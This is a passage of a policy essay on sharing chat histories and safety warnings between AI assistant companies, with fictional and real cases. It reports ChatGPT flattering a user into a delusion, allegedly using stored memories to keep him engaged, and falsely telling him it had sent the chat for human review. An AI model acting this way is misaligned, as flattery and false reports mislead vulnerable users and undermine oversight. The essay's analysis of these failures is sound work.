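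Nissenbaum built her theory on the work of Michael Walzer, a political philosopher who argued that an advantage in one sphere of life, such as money, should not bring power in others. A company with all of Colin's conversations would know about his debts, his separation, his tablets and his clients. It could use what it learned in one part of his life to influence him in another, for instance by advertising a loan on a night when he felt desperate. Under Nissenbaum's test, this shift in power is a possible harm even if the company never leaks anything.

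In a related allegation about a single assistant, Brooks's complaint alleges that ChatGPT used stored memories to write follow-up prompts that kept him engaged. No court has ruled on this. In February 2026, the Superior Court of California listed his suit among several against OpenAI for joint handling (*ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, 2026). Memory does seem to make models more agreeable, since *PersistBench* (2026) found that they endorsed users' beliefs much less often with memory off.

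A company that holds a person's whole history may also fail to notice its own product's mistakes. After the delusion broke, ChatGPT told Brooks that it had sent their conversation to OpenAI for human review, which it could not do. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, studied the transcript. OpenAI had tools that could detect the excessive agreement but had not connected them to the rest of its safety system, he told Nolan (2025, *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation*). When Adler ran OpenAI's tools on one conversation of more than 200 messages, they rated 86% of ChatGPT's messages as unwavering agreement, according to Milton. OpenAI told Nolan that the conversations involved an earlier version and that it had since improved how ChatGPT responds to people in distress.

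Brooks escaped the error because he could consult Gemini, which comes from a company that had no part in it. Another user might need a different assistant to correct Gemini, and nobody can know in advance which assistant will need correcting. Fortune (2026) reports on a lawsuit over Gemini's alleged role in the death of a man named Gavalas. Members of the support group that Brooks helped to found have described unsettling conversations with both Gemini and Claude.

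Keeping each assistant's history separate would only partly limit this kind of power, since a company such as Google also holds many users' email and searches. The argument also depends on who holds the record, so it is weaker against a shared history that the user controls.

### What a fresh assistant misses

Supporters of sharing reply that an assistant without the history also lacks the facts that would show danger. As Milton describes it, Brooks's question of 24 May was about packing puzzles and didn't mention missed meals, heavy cannabis use or ten hours a day of chatting. Gemini could tell him that the theory was false, but it had no reason to ask how he was and no sign that the news might be dangerous. Brooks later said that he had suicidal thoughts after the belief collapsed.

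ChatGPT did have those signs but, according to the Times, recognised his distress only after he wrote that the experience had made his mental health 2,000 times worse. A separate assistant seems best suited to checking claims that can be judged without knowing the person. It is poorly suited to judging the person's condition, though in this case the assistant with the full record did no better.

Users can also keep asking different assistants until one agrees with them. If each assistant independently endorses a false belief 30% of the time, the chance of at least one endorsement is 51% with two assistants and 83% with five. When Brooks first asked Gemini, its praise briefly reassured him about what ChatGPT was saying. Warning people about flattery may not be enough. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) modelled a perfectly rational user who knows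 the chatbot may be flattering them. The flattery still made that user more likely to form a false belief.

Brooks's older brother had both a fresh view and the facts. He visited, was shocked by what he saw and told Brooks to snap out of it. By then, Milton writes, Brooks trusted ChatGPT more than he trusted his brother, and Brooks began to play down the theory when they spoke.

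## The proposal that users carry their own history

Allan Brooks moved his history from ChatGPT to Gemini by pasting messages for half an hour. Since March 2026, Anthropic and Google have offered features that automate part of this transfer. Supporters of portability also want each person to decide which assistants receive their history. That would address one objection to a shared history, that no single company should hold all of it. But it would help reveal danger only if the history people transfer contains signs of it.

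### How a transfer works today

Claude can import a summary of a user's history written by the user's old assistant. According to Anthropic's *Import and export your memory from Claude*, the user pastes a ready-made prompt into the old assistant to request every stored memory and anything else it has learned from past conversations, with dates and in the user's own words where possible. The request covers instructions about tone, personal details such as job and family, projects, tools and "any other stored context", with nothing omitted. The user then pastes the answer into Claude's settings. Claude extracts what it treats as key information and saves it as separate entries, which the user can review. Anthropic describes the feature as experimental and warns that Claude may not take in some imported memories.

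Jimenez (2026) complained in *Claude Import Memory Is Just a Prompt, Not a Migration* that anyone could have used such a prompt in 2023. He is right that the import is just a prompt, and this matters for safety. OpenAI sends nothing to Anthropic. Claude gets only a description of the person that another model wrote on request, although Anthropic's *Switch to Claude without starting over* promises a first conversation that "feels like your hundredth."

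Gemini has accepted both summaries and full conversations since 26 March 2026, when Google announced the feature in *Make the switch* (Sanglaji, 2026). The summary works much as it does for Claude. To move conversations, the user asks the old provider for a ZIP file and uploads it to Gemini. Google allows five files a day of up to 5 GB each and warns that the process may take a day (*Import from other AI platforms to Gemini Apps*). The user can then search the old chats and continue them in Gemini. Only the text moves, not images, generated files or project files (*Transfer your history to Gemini*). The feature is for adults with personal accounts, and at launch Google did not offer it in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. Google was still promoting it in November (*ICYMI*, 2026).

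*How to Divorce Your Chatbot* (Tech and Social Cohesion, 2026) reports that Meta also lets people import chat files. According to Meta, users can download a copy of their data from its assistant or have Meta send one to an outside service at regular intervals, though the copy omits anything they have deleted.

It is easier to take a history out of ChatGPT than to bring one in. OpenAI's *Exporting your ChatGPT history and data* describes a ZIP file with the user's chat history and other account data. The file can take seven days to arrive, and the download link expires after 24 hours. The page describes no way to load another assistant's history into ChatGPT, though users can paste text into a chat. In *The shifting locus of AI portability* (2026), the Data Transfer Initiative, which works with technology companies on moving personal data between services, calls progress so far "inconsistent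 and very incomplete" and notes that a post about portable memory on OpenAI's developer forum got no traction.

### What happens to Colin's history on the way

Suppose Colin, the fictional bookkeeper, decides at the end of March to leave ChatGPT. He can't decide on a replacement, so he imports a summary into Claude and uploads his chat file to a personal Gemini account. The table shows the likely result, based on the providers' descriptions.

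| What ChatGPT has | Summary imported into Claude | Chat file imported into Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| His preference for short paragraphs | Probably kept | Not as a setting, unless he pastes it in separately |
| The March letter to his landlord | At most a line about the flat | Full text |
| The January remark about next winter | May be lost or reworded | Full text, near the end of a long chat about household costs |
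| His antidepressants | Probably dropped on default settings | Full text |
| Divorce papers in a project | Probably missing | Perhaps the chats, but not the files |
| Temporary chats from his bad nights | Missing | Probably missing |
| A safety summary, if OpenAI wrote one | Probably missing | Unknown |

The January remark will reach Claude's memory only if ChatGPT's memory process noted it, ChatGPT includes it in the list, and Claude extracts it. If each step had a 70% chance of keeping the remark, the chance of it getting through all three would be about 34% (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). The last step may be the strictest, because Anthropic says that Claude's memory focuses on work and may not retain imported personal details unrelated to it. Colin could add the remark himself, but he would do so only if he wanted Claude to know about it.

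The remark could also change during the transfer. A model summarizing Colin's words about not being around next winter might write "worried about next winter", which could be read as concern about his heating bill. The prompt's request for the user's own words should reduce this risk, but the old assistant can quote only the words still in its context. The title of Engadget's *Here's how to switch from ChatGPT to Claude without losing any information* overstates how much the transfer preserves.

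Gemini gets the exact words, but they are in one old chat among perhaps hundreds, and its software still has to retrieve that chat when Colin asks about something else, just as ChatGPT's did. The file also includes ChatGPT's replies. If Brooks had uploaded his three weeks of conversation, Gemini would have had every message in which ChatGPT praised chronoarithmics. A summary would have been shorter but perhaps no better, since ChatGPT would have written it while still endorsing the theory.

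None of the three providers' pages on importing and exporting mentions safety notes. OpenAI keeps its safety summaries separate from memory, so a prompt asking for memories would probably not produce one. The ZIP file contains "other relevant account data", but OpenAI doesn't specify whether that includes a safety summary. Anthropic and Google don't describe what their assistants would do with an imported safety note. On present evidence, earlier judgements about a user's safety probably do not transfer when the user moves between assistants.

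### What the law requires

Article 20 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right to receive personal data they have provided to a company, in a machine-readable format, and to take it to another company. They can also ask the first company to send the data directly where that is technically feasible. Cobun Zweifel-Keegan, a privacy lawyer, traces the idea behind this right to principles for computerised records that are more than fifty years old.

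Colin's own messages count as data he provided. The AI Downside's *Can You Get Your Data Out of an AI Tool?* (2026) explains that the right also covers data a company observed about a person, such as Colin's login times, but not data a system inferred or generated. A note that he rents a flat is close to something he provided, since he typed that information. A note that he seems low in the evenings is an inference, and so is a safety summary, which records a judgement about risk. Article 20 also applies only where a company relies on the person's consent or on a contract. A company that keeps safety notes on another legal ground, such as protecting its users, would have a second reason to leave them out.

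The same law also gives people a broader right to see their own personal data, which can include inferences about them. Colin might therefore be able to learn that OpenAI holds a safety summary about him without having the right to make OpenAI send it to Anthropic.

Article 20 binds the company a person is leaving but doesn't oblige the new one to accept anything. When Google launched its import feature, people in the EU had the legal right to take their chats out of ChatGPT but couldn't load them into Gemini. Direct transfers between companies are also rare. In *A turning point for AI portability*, the Data Transfer Initiative doubts that technical difficulty could be the reason, given what AI can now do. *Dismantling the Barriers to Personal Data Portability* (Borem and Dusseault, 2026) names three barriers: tools that are hard to use, systems that don't work together, and a lack of trust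 between services.

Lawmakers may push harder for portability. The Open Markets Institute and others have asked the European Commission to bring chatbots under the Digital Markets Act, which puts extra duties on the largest technology companies. In the United States, Utah's Digital Choice Act already requires portability, though for social media.

### What a better transfer would include

The Data Transfer Initiative's *The path forward for AI personal data portability* sets out five principles. People should be able to download their data and have one AI service send it directly to another. Portability should cover the personal data a service uses to customise its behaviour, but not the model or its training data. Transfer tools should follow an open specification and work in both directions. Services should communicate through open protocols without unduly restrictive terms. Companies that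 exchange data directly should vet each other's privacy and security.

The principle about customisation goes beyond Article 20 and could affect safety. A safety summary changes how ChatGPT replies to Colin, so on a plain reading it is personal data that customises the service and should be portable. The Data Transfer Initiative doesn't draw this conclusion, and OpenAI might object that another company shouldn't keep a temporary note for longer than intended.

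The initiative has also designed a common format. *An inflection point for personal AI portability* (Data Transfer Initiative, 2024) announced the work, which began with Inflection, the company behind the assistant Pi, as the company was turning towards business customers in August 2024. The initiative's *AI & Data Portability* describes the current version, the AI Conversation Schema, as a structured layout for messages, context and metadata (information about the messages). A safety note could in principle be included as metadata, but the description doesn't mention one.

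A shared format that labels each message with its author and date would preserve context that a pasted summary easily loses. The initiative itself has suggested that AI services may be able to interpret data in any layout, which might make a shared format seem unnecessary. That ability is probably good enough for learning someone's taste in restaurants, but signs of danger depend more on who wrote a sentence and when. "There's no point any more" is more worrying if Colin typed it last week than if ChatGPT wrote it two years ago while summarising a novel.

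The initiative runs a registry that checks whether companies that receive personal data store it securely and whether their consent forms match what they do with it. These checks examine the companies' practices, so they wouldn't catch instructions that someone had planted in the imported text.

### What a careful user takes out

People may not want to move their whole history. Tech and Social Cohesion argues that without a way to choose, someone who wants to move their conversations about a job search must also move those about a health scare and an argument with a sister, or move nothing. Whatever they move then falls under the new company's terms, including its rules on training AI. Exporting the history also creates a risk, because carrying a phone with a readable record of everything they have told an assistant could endanger someone at a checkpoint in a war zone.

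The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), an American advocacy group, has built an open-source tool called Selective Memory to give people that choice. According to Tech and Social Cohesion, the tool reads a file exported from ChatGPT or Claude and uses keyword and pattern rules to flag conversations that may be sensitive, such as those about health, finances or location. The user decides which conversations to keep and what to redact, then saves a clean file for the new assistant. The tool runs entirely on the user's device. It is still a prototype, and users have to install the programming language Python and go through conversations one by one. CDT presents it as "a demonstration to prompt action from prominent AI companies."

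Selective Memory does what a privacy tool should do, but this conflicts with safety because the conversations a careful user removes may be the ones that show danger. If Colin ran his ChatGPT file through it, the rules would probably flag his mention of antidepressants as health and his January conversation as finance. If he then deleted the January conversation because he is embarrassed about money, he would also delete his remark about next winter, which contains no obvious keyword and which he may have forgotten making. Gemini would then receive a letter to a landlord and some recipes.

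With the invented numbers used earlier for Colin's three signs, losing the January remark would cut an assistant's estimate of the danger from about 50% to 9% if the signs were independent, and from about 4% to 2% if they overlapped. Deletions are also unlikely to be random, since someone hiding a crisis has more reason than most to remove entries from the file. Doctors face a similar gap when patients seal part of a medical record.

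CDT has a good answer to part of this criticism. If Colin couldn't remove the January conversation, he might transfer nothing, and Gemini would still lack the remark. Letting users choose what to transfer reduces safety only for those who would otherwise have transferred everything, and it gives the new assistant more history from everyone else.

However, a cleaned history could mislead a model in a way that having no history would not. An assistant with six months of Colin's recipes and tidy letters might treat him as if he were coping. A marker in place of each deleted conversation, such as "health conversation removed", might prompt a careful assistant to ask about it. But the marker would also reveal that Colin had something to hide, which could defeat the purpose of deleting the conversation.

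Users who control their history can also add to it. Colin has never told any assistant about his week in hospital two winters ago. If he wanted Claude to take his low moods seriously and was willing to write about that week, he could add one line during the import, and that line might help more than the rest of his history.

### Being able to leave

Many supporters of portability care more about the freedom to leave an assistant than about the record itself. The Data Transfer Initiative argues that when people can move their data, companies must compete on quality instead of trapping users, which gives them a reason to make their products safer. *We Need to Control Personal AI Data*, a Tech Policy Press article by Chris Riley, who writes for the initiative, treats control over personal data as the most important neglected question in technology policy. Tech and Social Cohesion calls the freedom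 to leave "a safety feature" and points out that rankings of assistants, such as KORA, which covers child safety, are of little use to people who would lose everything by switching.

Some of the evidence already described supports letting users carry their own history. Moore and colleagues found that models differed so much in their replies to the same delusional conversations that switching assistants could protect someone more than any record they brought along. Being able to import their history would also make leaving easier for people like those in Pyo and colleagues' diary study who stayed with a familiar assistant to avoid explaining themselves again. The Bennett School of Public Policy (2025) warned that companies may later try to lock users in, even though most now allow downloads.

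But a person has to recognise that an assistant is unsafe before leaving it. Brooks trusted ChatGPT for most of his three weeks, so an export button would have made no difference to him. Portability also makes it easier to leave a safe assistant for a more agreeable one. A user who is tired of Claude suggesting a doctor could take the whole conversation to an assistant that doesn't. Companies would then gain customers by pleasing such users, and safety would improve only if enough customers wanted it.

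Carrying their history to a new assistant may also make some users less safe. Gemini seems to have helped Brooks partly because it had none of the earlier conversation, and the assistants that Moore and colleagues tested discouraged self-harm less often when they had a longer history. Someone escaping a delusion would probably do best to take only their preferences and perhaps a few facts about their health, while someone in a long depression might need to bring more of their history. Current import features don't distinguish between these users.

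Apptopia's figures suggest that most people who add a second assistant keep using the first. For them, an import copies part of the history once, but later conversations are again split between the two assistants.

### A copy or a shared store

ChatGPT's export can take seven days and Gemini's import can take one more day, so the copied history can be up to eight days old when Gemini starts using it. If Colin repeated the process every 30 days with those delays, the newest copy in Gemini would be between 8 and 38 days old. Brooks's episode lasted 21 days, so Gemini might receive nothing about an episode like his until after it had ended.

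Repeating the process also takes effort. An import into Anuma, a service that offers several models, is a one-time copy, and later chats need another export, according to its help page *Importing conversations*. Meta's scheduled exports would remove some of the work if another assistant could receive them. Google lets users upload a newer file, which adds new conversations and overwrites those from the last import. If Colin had deleted an imported chat from Gemini in the meantime, the new file would presumably bring it back.

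A shared store would avoid these delays. Colin would keep his history in one place instead of copying it from one company to another, and each assistant would read it and add to it with his permission. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Portable Memory* proposes such a layer, the Human Context Protocol, which lets the user share information selectively by role, consent and purpose. In *Memory Belongs to the User*, Kryvoblotskyi, Stulova and Hamolia (2026) propose an open standard for the memories themselves. They object that today's assistants store memories in incompatible forms and that users have no way to prove a memory has been deleted. In their format, each deletion is itself a record and must reach everything derived from the deleted text. With one-time copies, Colin would have to find and delete each copy himself.

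Commercial products already do part of this. MemoryPlugin imports ChatGPT and Claude histories from exported files and can synchronise Gemini and DeepSeek chats through a browser extension.

A store can help detect danger by making earlier remarks available when an assistant needs them. If Colin told ChatGPT on Monday that he couldn't picture next winter, Claude could read the remark on Tuesday when he asked about tablets and alcohol. But Claude could read it only if Colin's permissions allowed it. Suppose he lets Claude read only his health information. The remark came up in a conversation about household costs, so the store might file it under money and withhold it. His history would then be split by subject instead of by company. That is closer to Nissenbaum's idea of privacy, but Claude could still miss the remark.

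A shared store would also spread mistakes faster than a one-time copy. A second assistant could repeat the first one's false endorsements in either case, but a copy includes only what the user moved on one day, while a store could pass ChatGPT's latest endorsement to every other assistant by the next message. The store could reduce this problem by keeping users' words but not assistants' replies, though then a second assistant couldn't discover that the first had been giving dangerous advice.

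Portability could also help to detect danger without giving any assistant the whole history. The Data Transfer Initiative describes a German start-up, Helmit, whose software scans children's exported social media data for signs of danger on the device itself. Similar software could read Colin's exports from ChatGPT, Claude and his personal Gemini account together on his own device. Selective Memory already reads two of these files locally and flags conversations about health, although its keyword rules would probably miss the remark about next winter. As an adult, Colin would have to install the software himself and keep adding new exports, at a time when he may have little energy for either. If the software found signs of danger, he would be the only person warned.

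## The proposal that companies share only warnings

Sharing only warnings would alert someone other than Colin without passing on his conversations. Suppose OpenAI's systems detected his January remark about next winter. Anthropic might then receive a notice containing little more than "possible suicide risk, serious, 14 January, expires 13 February". Claude would have a reason to take extra care over his question about sleeping tablets and alcohol, but the notice would include nothing about his rent or his divorce.

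No such exchange seems to exist between AI assistants yet. The closest things to it are a scheme in which technology companies warn each other about child abusers, OpenAI's notices to users' chosen contacts or to the police, and the American databases that let doctors see what other doctors have prescribed.

### Decisions the companies would have to make

The proposal's usefulness depends heavily on the threshold for sending a notice. In the earlier calculation with invented numbers, each of Colin's three signs alone indicated a danger of only about 1%. If providers send warnings only when they estimate the danger at 10% or more, none of his three assistants' providers sends a notice, and nobody puts the signs together. Because companies share only their conclusions, the proposal works best when one company has already seen something alarming, such as a plan with a date, and the person then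 takes a harmless-looking question to another assistant. A 1% threshold would trigger notices about Colin, but also about a great many people who are merely tired or heartbroken.

The companies would also have to work out that the Colin on ChatGPT is the Colin on Claude. They could do this without sharing readable email addresses by turning each address into a hash, a code that is always the same for the same input. Anthropic would compute the codes for its own customers' addresses and look for the one OpenAI sent. This gives Colin limited protection, because anyone with a list of addresses can do the same computation. It would also miss the Gemini account at his office, which uses a different address. And if he and his wife had shared an account, a warning about one of them could be applied to the other.

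A warning needs an end date, which is awkward to choose. A warning held by another company should arguably expire at least as fast as OpenAI's own safety summaries. But Colin's remark was about a winter most of a year away, and the warning could expire before then.

Colin can appeal the warning only if the companies tell him about it, but telling him may lead him to stop confiding in any assistant or to move to one outside the scheme. Even if he knows about the warning, he may not be sure whether to complain to OpenAI, which judged his remark, or to Anthropic, which changed how Claude answers him. Winning an appeal at OpenAI would do little for him unless the retraction reached every company that had received the warning. He would also have to persuade a stranger that he isn't suicidal, which is hard to prove.

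### What Thrive and Lantern share

Two existing schemes show how companies have handled some of these decisions. One of them, Thrive, deals with suicide and self-harm. Meta founded it with Snap and TikTok and worked with the Mental Health Coalition to set it up. Davis (2024) announced it for Meta in *Preventing Suicide and Self-Harm Content Spreading Online*. The companies were to begin by exchanging hashes of images and videos that show graphic self-harm or promote suicide challenges, so that each could look for files that another had found. Davis wrote that these signals would not identify any account or individual. Thrive might stop a video from spreading, but it couldn't alert anyone to Colin, who only typed a sentence.

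Lantern is a scheme through which companies share information about people. The Tech Coalition, an industry body for child safety, launched it in 2023 to fight the online sexual exploitation of children. A company that finds abuse on its own service can send the others a signal, such as a web link, a hash, a code word or account details. BSR, a consultancy that assessed the scheme's effects on human rights, notes that the details can include a name, date of birth and contact information. Staff must check a signal by hand before sharing it, and a company that receives one must find a breach of its own rules before it acts.

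The Tech Coalition's *Lantern transparency report 2025* describes a case where this worked. Twitch, a video-streaming service, shared signals that led Meta to the Facebook account of a man who appeared to be exploiting several boys. He seemed to be head coach at a children's football academy in Britain, and posed as a teenage girl on Instagram. British police arrested him.

Companies shared 983,602 signals through Lantern in 2025, of which 6,941, fewer than 1%, were account details. The signals led companies to act against at least 31,504 accounts that year, down from 102,082 in the Tech Coalition's *Lantern Transparency Report 2024*. Companies report results voluntarily and are still changing how they track them, so the fall doesn't prove that Lantern is getting worse. But the Tech Coalition also mentions a decline in signals with account details, and wants more recent signals because companies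 have often already dealt with the older activity. It counts enforcement actions but doesn't say how many signals pointed to innocent people, which anyone designing a suicide warning would want to know. BSR recommended looking into outside audits and access for trusted researchers.

The Tech Coalition's *Advancing child safety through signal sharing* shows OpenAI's logo among Lantern's 35 participants, and Meta, which runs the assistant Meta AI, helped to found both schemes. Lantern covers only child exploitation, so taking part doesn't mean that assistants exchange warnings about users in distress. In 2025, all 5,641 of its signals about AI-related content came from social media companies, and the most common kind was a link to an app that creates fake nude images. The Tech Coalition planned a 2026 working group for companies that offer AI services.

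Lantern's main safeguard, the second company's own investigation, would be hard to copy for suicide warnings. When Meta gets a signal from Twitch, its staff can look at the Facebook account and see the abuse for themselves. If Anthropic got a warning about Colin and looked at his chats with Claude, it would find a question about sleeping tablets. It could dismiss the warning for lack of confirmation, which would leave Colin no better off. Or it could act on OpenAI's word, but then nobody would have checked OpenAI's judgement.

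Another of Lantern's rules would be easier to adopt. When the apparent abuser is a minor, the company that found the abuse takes extra care in deciding whether to share the information, and the Tech Coalition helps restrict it to the company directly concerned. A warning about Colin could likewise go only to companies where he has an account, though the sender would need a way to identify them.

### Telling a trusted person or the police

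A notice through ChatGPT's trusted-contact feature avoids several of these problems. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes the steps. Colin could nominate one adult, say his sister, who would have a week to accept. If automated monitoring detected talk of self-harm that suggested a serious safety concern, ChatGPT would tell him that OpenAI might notify her and suggest ways to start a conversation with her himself. OpenAI's staff would then review the case, aiming to finish within an hour. If they agreed the concern might be serious, OpenAI would send his sister an alert saying only that self-harm had come up in a worrying way, with a request to check in on him and a link to expert guidance.

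Colin supplied his sister's details, so nobody has to match accounts. She also knows about his week in hospital, so a two-line notice would mean more to her than to Claude, and she can ring or visit him. But the feature helps only people who set it up, and Colin can remove her whenever he likes. It also covers only what he writes to ChatGPT, so his question to Claude about the tablets would never count towards a notice.

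A company can refer a user to the police without the user's consent. In *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), OpenAI said it might refer imminent threats of serious physical harm to others, but was not referring self-harm cases, out of respect for users' privacy. *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) reserves police referrals for "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". Automated systems flag conversations, trained staff read them in context, and a smaller number of cases go on to a deeper investigation with structured criteria. Users can appeal a ban, but the policy describes no way to appeal a referral. Under these rules, OpenAI would not call the police about Colin. It might have called them about a young woman in British Columbia, and the company now thinks it should have a lower bar for such cases.

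### Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at their home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then killed five students and a teacher at the local secondary school before killing herself. Around two dozen others were hurt. Bond (2026), in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, reports the claim in one victim's lawsuit that OpenAI's systems had flagged Van Rootselaar's ChatGPT account eight months before the attack for "gun violence activity and planning."

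O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, set out the company's version of events in a letter to Canada's AI minister. After the automated flag in June 2025, staff reviewed the account and OpenAI banned it. They did not tell the police, because they saw no credible and imminent planning. Van Rootselaar opened a second account. According to lawsuits quoted by Futurism, she did so quickly. OpenAI has a system for catching banned users who return, but the company discovered this account only after her name became public.

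Victims, families and the province dispute part of this. Their lawsuits allege that OpenAI's own investigators saw a credible threat and recommended calling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), but that others in the company overruled them. OpenAI denies that public relations played any part in the decision. No court has tested the allegations. Outsiders can't judge who is right about the threat because nobody has published the conversations, and OpenAI refused to give them to the provincial government (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*).

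A warning to other AI companies would probably have changed little. The second account was also with OpenAI, so the company that needed the warning already had it. OpenAI failed to link the two accounts on its own service before the attack, so companies that compared hashed email addresses might well have missed her too.

Companies outside AI also had warning signs. Van Rootselaar had made a simulation of a mall shooting on the game platform Roblox. Roblox removed her account the day after the attack and said that the simulation had received only seven visits, since people could open it only through a separate app for developers (CTV News' *Here’s what we know about the Tumbler Ridge shooter*). If OpenAI had sent Roblox a signal in June 2025 and she had already built the simulation, Roblox staff might have found it. Together, the two companies' evidence might have looked more like planning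 than either piece did alone. Lantern has produced matches of this kind. In one child exploitation case from Brazil, Meta shared Discord usernames and links, and Roblox used them to find other accounts of a user it had already banned.

The police could have made the most use of a warning. Officers had already visited the family's home several times over mental health concerns, according to CFJC Today's *‘Nomadic lifestyle’ of Tumbler Ridge shooter, who created shopping mall massacre game* (2026). A report of conversations about gun violence would have given them a reason to review what they already knew. Whether one telephone call could have prevented the tragedy, as British Columbia's lawsuit claims, depends on what the officers would have found and been able to do.

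This required only a lower threshold for calling the police, not a new system for sharing between AI companies. OpenAI's staff considered the conversations serious enough for a ban but not for a referral, so a scheme that sent a warning with every such ban would have included her, while one that used the standard for police referral would not. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had since made its criteria more flexible, because a user may never mention the target, means and timing of an attack, and that it would refer the same account today. She also promised direct points of contact with Canadian police. The province says that OpenAI met its officials the day after the shooting without mentioning the account, then asked a day later for contact details for the RCMP, according to the website SeekYourSounds.

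Trusted Contact did not exist at the time, and it covers only self-harm. Extending it to violence could endanger the person a user nominates, since that person may live in the same house, and Van Rootselaar's first victims were her mother and half-brother.

### How often a warning would be wrong

With its looser criteria, OpenAI should catch more cases like this one, but officers will also visit more people who threaten nobody. SeekYourSounds reports that OpenAI cited the distress such visits cause as a reason to avoid excessive referrals.

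A detector with a low error rate can still produce mostly false warnings when few users are at risk. Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 of a million users are at acute risk, and that a detector catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It would give 800 true warnings (0.80 × 1,000), miss the other 200 people at risk, and give 9,990 false warnings (0.01 × 999,000). Only about 7% of the warnings would be right (800 ÷ 10,790). The 1% error rate applies to 999 people for every one at risk, so it would have to fall to about 0.08% for half of the warnings to be right.

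The assumed number of people at risk is at least plausible. OpenAI has estimated that in a given week 0.15% of users, or 1,500 in a million, have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, according to EMARKETER's *New mental health safeguards for ChatGPT are working, OpenAI says*. But that figure is based on what people write, so it includes some who are not in acute danger and misses some who are.

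Staff can remove many false warnings. Suppose they confirm 90% of the true ones and 5% of the false ones. Agreement between providers could also help. The last two rows of the table assume that every user talks to three assistants, each with the same detector, and that the detectors' errors are independent.

| When a warning goes out | True warnings | False warnings | Share that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
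| One provider's detector flags the user | 800 | 9,990 | 7% |
| One provider's detector flags the user and its staff agree | 720 | 500 | 59% |
| At least one of three detectors flags the user | 992 | 29,671 | 3% |
| At least two of three detectors flag the user | 896 | 298 | 75% |

If every provider passed on each flag without review, the scheme would catch almost everyone at risk but produce 30 false warnings for each true one. Waiting for two providers to agree looks far better, but it would miss people who show signs of danger to only one assistant, as someone with a split history may. Providers would also raise false alarms about the same person more often than is assumed in the table, since a novelist may ask all three assistants about the same suicide scene. And if Anthropic's staff read OpenAI's warning before they look at Colin's chats, their agreement is weaker evidence that he is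 at risk.

Having staff review flags is expensive. O'Leary writes of hundreds of millions of users. With 300 million users, the detector in the first row would produce about 3.2 million flags for staff to read. To reduce that number, a provider would need a much more accurate detector or would have to accept missing more people.

False alarms also build up over time. If the detector ran once a week and flagged a new random 1% of the people not at risk each time, about 41% of them would have had at least one false warning within a year. In practice it would flag many of the same people repeatedly, so the share would be lower. Still, if warnings never expired, more and more people would have a false one on record. If warnings expired after four weeks, at most about 4% of the people not at risk would have a false one at any time.

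A warning that is right 7% of the time can be accurate enough if the response is gentle. If Claude answers Colin's question about tablets and alcohol and adds a line asking how he has been sleeping, a false alarm takes only a few seconds of his time. Of the 10,790 people who got such a question, 800 would be at acute risk. But he might ask why Claude wanted to know, and an honest answer would reveal that two companies had communicated about him. The warning could also lead to a less gentle response than anyone intended. If it made Claude refuse for a month to discuss his medication, he might take a dangerous combination because nobody had told him about it.

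If companies called the police on the same warnings, officers would visit 12 or 13 people who are not at risk for every one who is. Even after the staff review in the table, about four visits in ten would be mistaken. Another company's warning is therefore a poor reason to call the police unless the provider that receives it also finds something alarming in its own conversations. A mistaken notice to a trusted contact would do more harm than a mistaken question but less than a mistaken police visit. Colin's sister might worry for an evening over nothing, but he accepted that possibility when he nominated her, and she could probably learn more from one phone call than OpenAI's reviewers could from the chat.

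## Whether more history helps a model notice danger

A warning from OpenAI would protect Colin only if it led Claude to answer him better. Shared histories and imports also depend on the assumption that more information improves a model's answers. No published study seems to have tested this across companies. Several groups have varied how much a model is told about a user within one system, and their results conflict. Extra history made some models more careful and others more willing to help with something harmful.

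### What OpenAI's safety summaries achieved

The nearest direct evidence comes from OpenAI's safety summaries, which carry information from one ChatGPT conversation into a later one. When a conversation contains signs of a serious risk of suicide, self-harm or harm to others, a model trained for safety reasoning writes a short factual note. ChatGPT uses the note only if it bears on a serious safety concern. Psychiatrists and psychologists advised OpenAI on when to write a note, how much of the past to cover and how long ChatGPT should consider it. OpenAI also trained ChatGPT to respond to this context, for example by calming a conversation or withholding dangerous details.

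OpenAI tested these changes on difficult conversations that imitated high-risk situations, and counted how often ChatGPT gave the intended safe reply. When the signs of danger were spread over several conversations, the rate of safe replies from GPT-5.5 Instant (then ChatGPT's default model) rose by 52% in cases of harm to others and by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm.

These gains are hard to interpret because OpenAI did not publish the starting rates. If the percentages are relative, as the wording suggests, a 52% gain could mean a rise from 60% to 91%, or a rise from 25% to 38%, with most of the dangerous cases still handled badly.

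The notes may not explain all of the improvement either, since OpenAI also changed ChatGPT's training. Within single long conversations, where the model already had the earlier messages and presumably needed no note, safe replies improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. Training alone may therefore explain much of the gain for suicide and self-harm. For harm to others, safe replies improved far more across conversations than within one, so the notes may have mattered more. This comparison is rough because the two sets of test conversations were different.

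In more than 4,000 evaluations, the notes averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The accuracy average could mean that the errors were small, with two-thirds of the notes scoring 4 and the rest 5, or that about one in six notes was badly wrong, with every note scoring either 5 or 1. A wrong note kept inside ChatGPT affects only that assistant, and only until the note expires. If OpenAI shared the note, Colin would encounter the same error in Claude and Gemini.

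OpenAI also checked ordinary chats and found no meaningful user preference between replies with and without the notes. That is reassuring, but it doesn't show the false-alarm rate, which is how often people who were never at risk received a needlessly cautious reply because of a note.

### What models miss without the facts

Advice that suits most people can be dangerous for someone in trouble. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro questions about health and money. Another language model rated the safety of each answer from 1 to 7.

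In the first study, the models that wrote the answers never received a description of the user. The judge rated the same answers with and without one. For highly vulnerable users, who might be ill, isolated and short of money all at once, the description lowered the judge's rating from 5 ("safe") to 3 ("somewhat unsafe"). For users with few such problems, the rating stayed the same or rose slightly.

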